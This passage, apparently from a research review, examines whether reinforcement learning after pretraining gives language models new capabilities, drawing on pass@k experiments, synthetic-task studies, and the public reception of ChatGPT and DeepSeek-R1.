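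The calculation also shows that the two sides can agree about the mechanism while describing its effect at different levels, with "sharpening" referring to each step and "new capability" to the whole problem. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can identify which steps to take, and neither is guaranteed.

### Tests that leave no room for a new capability

If a base model can already solve almost every problem on a test within 1,000 attempts, no trained model can do much better with the same number of attempts. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts. Training could have added at most 3.8 points at 256 attempts, so a crossover on that test was likely from the start.

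*MATH-Beyond* (2025) introduced a test designed to avoid this ceiling. The test consists of competition-style problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail even with about 1,000 attempts, so any success by a trained version is fairly good evidence of a new capability. The RLVR models tested, including ProRL and DeepScaleR, did poorly even with 1,024 attempts. This result supports Yue and colleagues' view of those models, but it doesn't show that RLVR can't add capabilities, because a better method could score well on the same problems.

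Selecting problems that the base model failed introduces a small bias against it. The model may have failed some of them in all 1,024 attempts by chance, and will solve a few when tested again. A fair comparison therefore includes new attempts by the base model too.

### Distillation can raise the whole curve

A model can also learn from solutions written by a stronger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune several smaller Qwen and Llama models. Yue and colleagues compared one of these, a 7-billion-parameter model, to its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to a version trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts they tested. They concluded that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from its teacher.

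DeepSeek made a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. The small model improved more from training on R1's solutions than from extended reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning can help a model solve more problems than its base model even when the solutions don't come from another model. In a controlled experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either with GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions to 1,405 problems, then tested both versions on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by about 23 points, compared with about 12 for supervised fine-tuning. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts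 they solved only 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the crossover was statistically clear in just one version. The supervised version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

These results fit Li and Liu's account, in which information from outside a model can add behaviours that the model's own attempts would not reach. R1's reasoning was new to the small models, but R1 had developed much of it through reinforcement learning on V3-Base. A distilled model's rising curve can't show whether V3-Base could already have produced the same solutions.

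### From small models to frontier models

The largest base model that Yue and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, and most of the later experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. V3-Base has 671 billion. A larger model solves more problems at least occasionally, so its training groups will contain correct answers to harder questions. Reinforcement learning could then lose fewer rare solutions and find more combinations of steps. Yang's contrast between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models is consistent with this, but those models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

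Training budgets also differ. The longest run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero's used more than eleven times as many. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could eventually overtake the base model. Leading developers have since done much more post-training than DeepSeek did. Outside researchers usually can't repeat the comparison on the resulting models, because the developers don't release the base versions or the intermediate checkpoints.

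The type of task also matters. In nearly all these experiments, a model wrote one answer to a self-contained problem and received a single reward. An agent that runs code, reads the error and tries again gets new information at every step. Yue and colleagues suggested that training on such multi-step tasks might produce experience that a base model could not generate by itself.

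## Experiments on small models whose earlier training is known

Nobody can list everything a commercial base model has learned from trillions of tokens of text. When such a model solves a new kind of problem after fine-tuning, the ability may be new, or the model may have learned it earlier from text that no researcher has examined. Some researchers therefore teach a model particular skills, withhold others, and then fine-tune it to see what changes. Most of these models are small, and the tasks are artificial, such as counting letters or rearranging digits.

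### Old skills that survive fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the pretraining examples involved counting the letter *a* and 0.1% involved counting *b*. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, sometimes using only strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get all of these right by counting *a* and adding one.

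The fine-tuned models did well only on strings with that regularity, and simple probes could still recover the number of *a*s from their internal states. In models fine-tuned with a low learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and reduced performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a "wrapper" around the old skill.

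They found a similar result in small models that write children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and fine-tuning then taught them to leave twists out. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of stories had a twist, and 30 steps of retraining raised the share to 56%. A control model that had never trained on twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

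These experiments show that a skill can survive training that seems to remove it, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't add skills. The models learned to count *b* when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and included some strings on which the shortcut failed, even though pretraining had included very little of that task.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports a related effect in thirteen pairs of language models, where a tuned model went back to its precursor's behaviour when given the precursor's internal activations. In one case, a model tuned on bad medical advice gave safe advice again.

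### Teaching a model to combine functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary post-trained model, and 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes".

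In the first stage, the model saw a function's code and worked out its output for various strings. The team kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups and trained the model on nested pairs from one group, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They then tested it on nested pairs from the other group, whose functions it had practised only one at a time.

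The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised training on the model's own correct answers.

| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on nested pairs | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| Reinforcement learning on nested pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to 15%.

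More reliable execution of single functions can't explain this. The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right, so if its errors were independent and it could combine functions, it should have scored about 81% on pairs. More than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting. Training on pairs eliminated that mistake, and most of the remaining errors were in carrying out a single function.

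On easier problems, with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as both made more attempts, which also happened in the experiments on public models. On harder problems, with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems the base models could already solve.

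The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model with basic Countdown training got about 17% of three-number problems right. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model without the basic Countdown training failed completely, so the skill of combining steps helped only when the model already knew the steps.

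The weak point is the starting model, because Llama had certainly seen nested functions in ordinary code. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that in a large pretrained model, learning to combine skills is hard to separate from amplifying a pattern that pretraining already supports. The first stage contained only single functions, so it may also have taught the model to ignore nesting that it could previously handle. Reinforcement learning would then have removed a wrapper of the kind Jain and colleagues describe. The combining skill was new relative to the model after the first stage, but perhaps not relative to the original Llama.

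### Shortcuts in a model trained from scratch

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a model only on an artificial grammar. Its rules replace short strings with single letters, so that "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". Each step in the pretraining data applied one rule, forwards or backwards. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

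The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts, mostly by merging rules. For example, it might turn "bae" straight into "a", combining the two rules above. No training example had contained such a step, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

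Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. The explanation lies in how each method uses failures. Suppose *n* of *G* answers to a problem are right, and a certain step appears in *k*⁺ of the right answers and *k*⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, then pushes the step's probability up or down roughly in proportion to

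*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*).

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a faulty step appears in 1 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 wrong ones. The step's frequency in right answers minus its frequency in wrong ones is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains the model to copy the right ones, including the one with the faulty step.

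Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because reinforcement learning produced these shortcuts only if the pretraining data had contained runs of several reductions in a row. Data with the same overall share of reductions, but with fewer of them in a row, worked much less well.

This is better evidence of a new capability than the experiment with Llama, because the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. But the length limit created much of the difficulty. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. The new capability would then be a faster way of doing something the model could already do.

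### When no complete solution turns up

In other experiments, models did not learn to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills greatly improved each skill, but that the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two at once. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never rewarded combining skills. That can't explain the result in *Select and Improve* (2026), where the training problems did require combining them. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small algebra problems helped only if the earlier supervised data had included some two-part chains.

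Qu offers a way to reconcile these results, based on two measurements taken before reinforcement learning. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within the largest practical number of attempts. For the second, the model attempts each step after being told which operation to perform and given the intermediate result, and its score is its success rate on the weakest step.

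If both scores are high, the model is in what Qu calls the amplification regime, and reinforcement learning can make its successes more frequent. A model that can do every step but almost never produces a whole solution is composition-limited. It may need examples of combined steps, easier problems or rewards for partial progress. A model that scores low on both is acquisition-limited and probably has to learn the missing steps first. If a model solves whole problems but fails the steps, the researcher has probably listed the wrong steps or the model is using a shortcut.

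Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem had two to four steps and used both F and G. The table shows the percentage of 150 problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

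| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

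After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models, because they produced no complete solutions to reward. It did improve Gemma, probably because Gemma already solved a few problems on rare occasions. Qu found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

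The number of complete solutions therefore predicted the outcome well, as long as Qu counted them on the training problems too. Measuring single steps predicted it less well. Models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples still scored about zero on G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu accepts that measuring single steps has not yet been shown to improve the predictions. But the table suggests that models learn to combine steps more easily when they already know each one, since 100 combined examples were enough for every model that knew both operations and for none that knew only F.

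Qu's account also fits the success with string functions. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model only on its own correct answers, so Llama must have solved some nested pairs before its second stage, and reinforcement learning could build on that ability.

### Problems at the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) looked for useful training problems between those a model already solves reliably and those it never solves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

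On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. On longer problems, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. The pretrained model could solve some problems of that length, but not reliably. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model could hardly ever solve. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations was less effective.

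Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute have been studying problems of different difficulty. This plausibly explains many of the results on public models, which often came from tests with little room for improvement. They recommend training on problems that the model fails at first but solves given more attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

They also varied the setting of the problems, for example a zoo or a school. Reinforcement learning did not enable the model to apply its reasoning to a setting that made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. It did when the setting made up 1%, even though those pretraining examples were all very simple.

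### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied how much pretraining a model had before reinforcement learning began. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. Reinforcement learning already worked after 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of the amount usually recommended for a model of this size. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from about 2% to 18%.

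The order of training affected whether the model seemed to gain new solutions. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a checkpoint. When applied after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the supervised stage. But supervised fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 substantially, and from 10 billion tokens onwards the two routes ended at about the same level. Reinforcement learning may have added less after supervised fine-tuning because the supervised examples had already taught the model much of what it could learn.

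The experiment has other limits. It allowed only 32 attempts, and base models in other studies often needed more to catch up. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them. The pretraining data was 20% mathematics, an unusually high share, and included FLAN's instruction data.

Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning data to pretraining made the gains much larger. A model four times as large scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but did not improve more from it. At this scale, the gain from reinforcement learning depended more on relevant pretraining data than on model size.

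### Skills missing from pretraining

Some skills may be hard to add after pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on school math solutions containing mistakes, each followed immediately by a correction, were more accurate than models trained on flawless solutions. Models pretrained on flawless solutions could not learn to correct errors through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

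Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, adds that fine-tuning all the weights also failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. "Too late" therefore means that a developer can still teach the skill, but only with so much training that Allen-Zhu regards it as continued pretraining. Some developers may now be able to train a model for that long.

The newer experiments in that work looked for basic skills that ordinary pretraining leaves out. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. One test gave the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly every model scored about 33%, the same as guessing among the three years. Only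 the 8-billion-parameter transformers, the standard type of language model, did better, at about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Without unrelated text, all the models found a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

Allen-Zhu recommends putting such reasoning examples into pretraining early. The test shows that a trillion tokens of good web text can leave a simple skill almost undeveloped. But Allen-Zhu tested only base models and relied on the earlier experiments to argue that post-training would fail to add the skill, so the test itself does not show this. A model that writes out its reasoning may not need the skill, since it can name the person with the same birth year and then look up the year.

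### What carries over to large models

Experiments on larger models support some of these findings. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. With up to 16 attempts per problem, the model after reinforcement learning solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for this method. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, the trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut that training had never required.

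*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. So the ability to combine skills can extend to longer chains in models of this size too. But the scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could already have solved the longer chains without this training if given more attempts.

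"Combining skills" may also cover several abilities that models learn at different rates. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and expressions with new forms. The models learned to split a problem into two balanced parts before they learned long, lopsided chains, and they remained unreliable on some lopsided forms. Success with one kind of combination is therefore weak evidence about another.

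The numerical thresholds are much less certain to carry over to large models. Zhang and colleagues used 10 billion tokens, so 1% is 100 million tokens, while 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data would be 148 billion. Nobody has shown whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and the answer could change the estimated threshold for a large model more than a thousandfold. Qu's regimes are also harder to apply outside artificial tasks, because a proof or a computer program can be divided into steps in many ways, and a model may fail at the steps a researcher chose but succeed with others.

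## ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1: two releases the public took for breakthroughs

Most people outside the field encountered post-trained models through two products: ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Many users and investors took each for a sudden advance. In both cases, developers could already use the base model, and part of what impressed people was a cheaper or easier way to use existing abilities.

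### What developers could already use

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020 and to everyone in November 2021. Users could connect their own software to it or type prompts into a web page called the Playground. By late 2022 the company had released several successors. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the history of these successors from OpenAI's documentation.

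| Model | Released | Starting point | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020 | GPT-3 base model | none |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | davinci | supervised |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 base model | none |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | supervised |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | a GPT-3.5 model | dialogues, then RLHF |

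The supervised models learned from human-written answers and from model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human judgements therefore shaped these models too, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Among the models available to developers, text-davinci-003 was the first in this line to be trained with both.

The names InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 have caused some confusion. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), in MIT Technology Review, describes the InstructGPT of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI's paper describes tuning GPT-3, and the history by Ye and colleagues agrees. OpenAI later also used the name InstructGPT for models built on GPT-3.5. It did not use the name GPT-3.5 in public until around ChatGPT's launch, so developers used a new base model for about eight months without being told.

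### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT's training recipe was close to InstructGPT's. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with its InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. For the reward model, trainers talked to the chatbot and then ranked several versions of one of its replies.

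One example in the announcement compares the two models' answers to a question that assumes Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then imagined what might have surprised him. OpenAI chose the example, so it illustrates the intended difference but does not show how often it occurred.

The other changes made the model easier to access. ChatGPT was free during its preview, and anyone could type a question on a web page and rephrase it if they disliked the answer. Users did not have to write a prompt whose natural continuation was the answer.

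OpenAI's staff were modest about the model. Jan Leike told Heaven that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously", and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. (The GPT-3.5 models had been available for eight and a half months.) John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT scored much the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more usable and better at inferring what people wanted. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact".

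These statements compare ChatGPT with the models OpenAI was selling in 2022. Most people who compared ChatGPT with an earlier OpenAI model probably had the GPT-3 of 2020 in mind. Less than two weeks after the launch, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) wrote that ChatGPT far exceeded what many researchers expected from their impression of the original GPT-3. Some of that difference came from a better base model, which had been trained on billions of lines of code as well as text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) recount that Fu and Khot suspected the code was partly responsible for the improvement from the 001 to the 002 models, especially in reasoning. In their own experiments, Petty and colleagues found that pretraining on code made performance more uneven across tasks and raised it on the tasks where models did best. That makes the suspicion plausible, but OpenAI has not published the comparison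 that would test it.

Crediting the whole change since GPT-3 to human feedback is therefore misleading. A fairer test compares models that share the GPT-3.5 base. Ye and colleagues compared such models on 21 language-understanding datasets and found that text-davinci-003 was about as good as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. The base model often did well too. With three examples in the prompt, it scored 97% at judging reviewers' opinions of particular laptop features. The version of ChatGPT later sold to developers scored 91%, and text-davinci-003 scored 86%. The base model's figure comes from only 100 samples, so small differences mean little, and these tasks are very different from what most people asked ChatGPT to do.

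Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, made a similar comparison. Its *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003 on sorting 250 restaurant and shop reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 91.6% and text-davinci-003 scored 87.2%, a gap of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. With no examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and roughly matched the older model's score with examples. The newer model was easier to use, but a user who put examples in the prompt could get about the same accuracy from the older one. FLAN had shown the same pattern on sentiment a year earlier.

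### How people reacted

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its release, according to Kahn's Fortune article *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which they thought was the fastest growth of any consumer internet application in twenty years.

New investment and competition quickly followed ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of up to $10 billion, and other investors were buying shares at a reported valuation of $29 billion. OpenAI had expected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of about $545 million. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. ChatGPT was not the only reason for the investment, since Microsoft had already put in $3 billion and OpenAI was testing a stronger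 model, GPT-4.

In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2023, 58% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 14% had tried it, so most of those who knew of it were relying on what others said or showed them. Pew also found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Much else happened in AI over those eight months, so the rise is at most partly a reaction to ChatGPT.

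OpenAI did not expect a response this large. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he would have guessed "one order of magnitude less of everything", and Leike told Heaven that the team did not know what was driving the popularity. Fedus and Schulman remembered positive reactions in earlier private testing, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers had been unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, and that OpenAI turned for a while to building expert chatbots before deciding to release this one. If Brockman is right, a tuned model on a chat page was not enough by itself to cause excitement. Free access let millions of people look for uses and post the best results, on a scale OpenAI's testers could not match.

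### The rhyming poems

Poems were among the most popular of these results. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported that ChatGPT's songs and poems had "left the internet abuzz". One explained quantum theory for a child in Snoop Dogg's style. Rhyme is a useful small test of a perceived leap because earlier models were conspicuously bad at it and anyone can hear whether a poem rhymes.

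The improvement in rhyming came with text-davinci-003, two days before ChatGPT. TechRadar's *GPT-3 is making even more art obsolete* described Playground users getting the model to write about relativity in the style of Keats. The business professor Ethan Mollick announced on 29 November that AI could now write rhyming poems. Scale called rhyme and metre the most notable improvement over text-davinci-002. Asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, the older model rhymed "descends" with "ends", then mostly stopped rhyming. The newer one rhymed "night" with "bright", "cold" with "bold" and "grace" with "lace". Both models came from the same base, so the difference most likely arose in post-training. Leike said OpenAI had done nothing special to teach rhyme.

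Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3's poetry since 2020, was impressed by ChatGPT at first but then concluded that it had not learned to rhyme in any general sense. These models receive text as tokens, which do not directly show how words sound. A base model can still learn many rhyming pairs because they appear together in songs and poems. Gwern argues that training rewarded rhyme because raters found it easy to judge and tended to prefer it. On this account, the model looked skilled because it settled on one kind of poem, in which it could always use a memorised pair, and avoided anything harder.

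The narrowness is well documented. *Bits of Grass* (2023) reports that GPT models asked for poems in the style of Walt Whitman mostly produced rhymed four-line stanzas, a form he did not use. They usually did so even after the user had pointed this out and asked for something else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) compares poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles with poems by people. The models defaulted to rhymed four-line stanzas in iambic metre, often written as "we" and full of words such as "heart", "echoes" and "whispers". This style sometimes appeared even when the prompt asked for another form.

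ChatGPT also had trouble following assigned rhyme schemes. *ByGPT5* (2022) reports a small test in which it had to write four-line poems with, for example, the first line rhyming with the third and the second with the fourth. It tended to put rhymes in arbitrary places, even with examples in the prompt. An automatic scorer rated its poems above those of a small specialised model in only 15% of pairs, but the researchers had built both the scorer and the specialised model.

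This evidence fits Gwern's account of the habit but doesn't establish the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen the raters' choices. A mild preference for rhyme among the raters would have been enough to produce the habit, since RLHF can turn a small majority into nearly constant behaviour. Gwern also notes that Anthropic's Claude, which learned largely from a model's judgements based on written principles, could vary its poetry much more than ChatGPT. When one user objected that ChatGPT had found rhymes for several unusual words, Gwern replied that this let the model choose its own answer, and that a proper test would ask it whether given pairs of words rhyme.

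A poem also needs planning, because a writer who thinks about the rhyme only at the last word will often get stuck. Gwern suspected that tuning had made the model plan further ahead. A reader suggested instead that the base model already looked ahead just as much, and that tuning made it act on what it found. Later work on other models gives some support to both. In *What's the plan?* (2026), altering a model's internal state at the end of a poem's first rhyming line changed both the later rhyme word and the words leading up to it. Measures of planning rose with model size and with instruction tuning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the base version of a small Gemma model often planned too when given programming tasks. In one case, the base version pursued a correct plan and an incorrect one at once, while the tuned version pursued only the correct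 one.

Rhyming was probably not a new capability by the test of accessible support, because text-davinci-002 sometimes produced rhymes. The direct check would be to ask the GPT-3.5 base model for 100 poems and count how many rhyme throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced the withdrawal of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the older GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so outsiders can no longer make even the simpler comparison between the tuned versions.

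The poems also show how a narrow improvement can look like a broad one. Each user read a few poems, and nearly all of them rhymed. Someone had to read dozens or ask for free verse to notice that they were all the same kind of poem.

### DeepSeek-R1

R1's release brought more new capability than ChatGPT's did, at least when R1 is compared with DeepSeek's own earlier assistant, V3. DeepSeek released V3 and its base model on 26 December 2024. R1 followed 25 days later and scored about twice as high as V3 on contest mathematics. OpenAI's o1 had already reached similar scores.

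The strongest reaction came on 27 January 2025, a week after the release. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that day, and shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then.

R1 combined four things that people could have been reacting to, and earlier releases had some of them without the others.

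| Release | Reasoning scores | Price | Weights | Reasoning shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | high | $60 per million output tokens | closed | summary only |
| R1-Lite-Preview (November 2024) | near those of o1's first version | free, with a daily limit | closed | in full |
| V3 (December 2024) | much lower | low | open | none |
| R1 (January 2025) | similar to o1's | $2.19 per million output tokens | open | in full |

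None of the first three caused a comparable fall in share prices. Strong reasoning, visible reasoning, and a low price with open weights had each appeared before, so none of them alone explains the fall.

Price probably mattered most to investors, who worried that developers might need fewer chips than expected. If R1 had been better than its rivals but just as expensive to train and run, demand for chips should have looked stronger, and Nvidia's shares would have had no obvious reason to fall. Most news reports cited V3's training cost of about $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek had published that figure a month before the fall, but R1's scores seem to have made people take it seriously, so the effects of capability and price are hard to separate. Nvidia's value later rose to about $5 trillion, which suggests that investors came to think cheaper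 models would not reduce spending on chips.

Openness mattered mainly to developers and researchers, who could download R1, run it on their own machines and train smaller models on its answers. For app users, the novelty was a free model that wrote out its reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI charged a subscription for o1 and hid most of its reasoning, so many of DeepSeek's new users had probably never tried a reasoning model. They were comparing R1 with the free version of ChatGPT, much as people in 2022 had compared ChatGPT with the 2020 version of GPT-3.

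OpenAI's response is consistent with this. On 31 January it gave free users access to a reasoning model, o3-mini, and a week later it began showing more of the model's reasoning. Neither change required a more capable model. But OpenAI had planned o3-mini before R1 came out, so only the timing and terms of access could have been a reaction to R1.

### Whether safety research sped up AI

ChatGPT's success was awkward for some people who worked on AI safety, because RLHF had begun partly as safety research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, wanted to train models on people's judgements of their actions. He expected the simple version to fail for very capable systems, but thought researchers had to build it before they could study and fix those failures. In early 2023 he defended this work, while Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued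 that it had hastened dangerous AI.

Habryka argued that developers had struggled to sell chatbots that insulted users or said controversial things, and that RLHF solved this problem. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was a considerably better base model than GPT-3, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar result. He attributed most of the excitement to a model trained for ordinary users, easy access to it, and the public's ignorance of how far language models had come. He thought public perception would soon have caught up anyway, with GPT-4 if not with ChatGPT.

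He also argued that keeping the gap open would not have been safer, because if people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first and more abruptly later, when they find out they were wrong.

The two put numbers on their disagreement. Habryka guessed that total spending on AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, using a very broad definition that included work inside large technology companies. He thought that a year's total could easily vary by half, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and he attributed $10 billion of that, or 8% to 20%, to ChatGPT.

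Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable, partly because so many other events could be credited with a similar effect. He later conceded that the variances of independent causes add, and that variance is the square of the typical effect. If annual spending typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes of $10 billion each could account for that variation, since 100 × 10² = 100². Once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he was willing to accept the figure.

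| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | about $10 billion |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | small | at least half |
| How much sooner ChatGPT's release brings AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The estimates in weeks differ mainly because Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano estimated that raising investment by 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would go much more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which gives 3 to 10 weeks. He added more for the chance that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google, and he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by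 half when he saw the figure of 100 million users.

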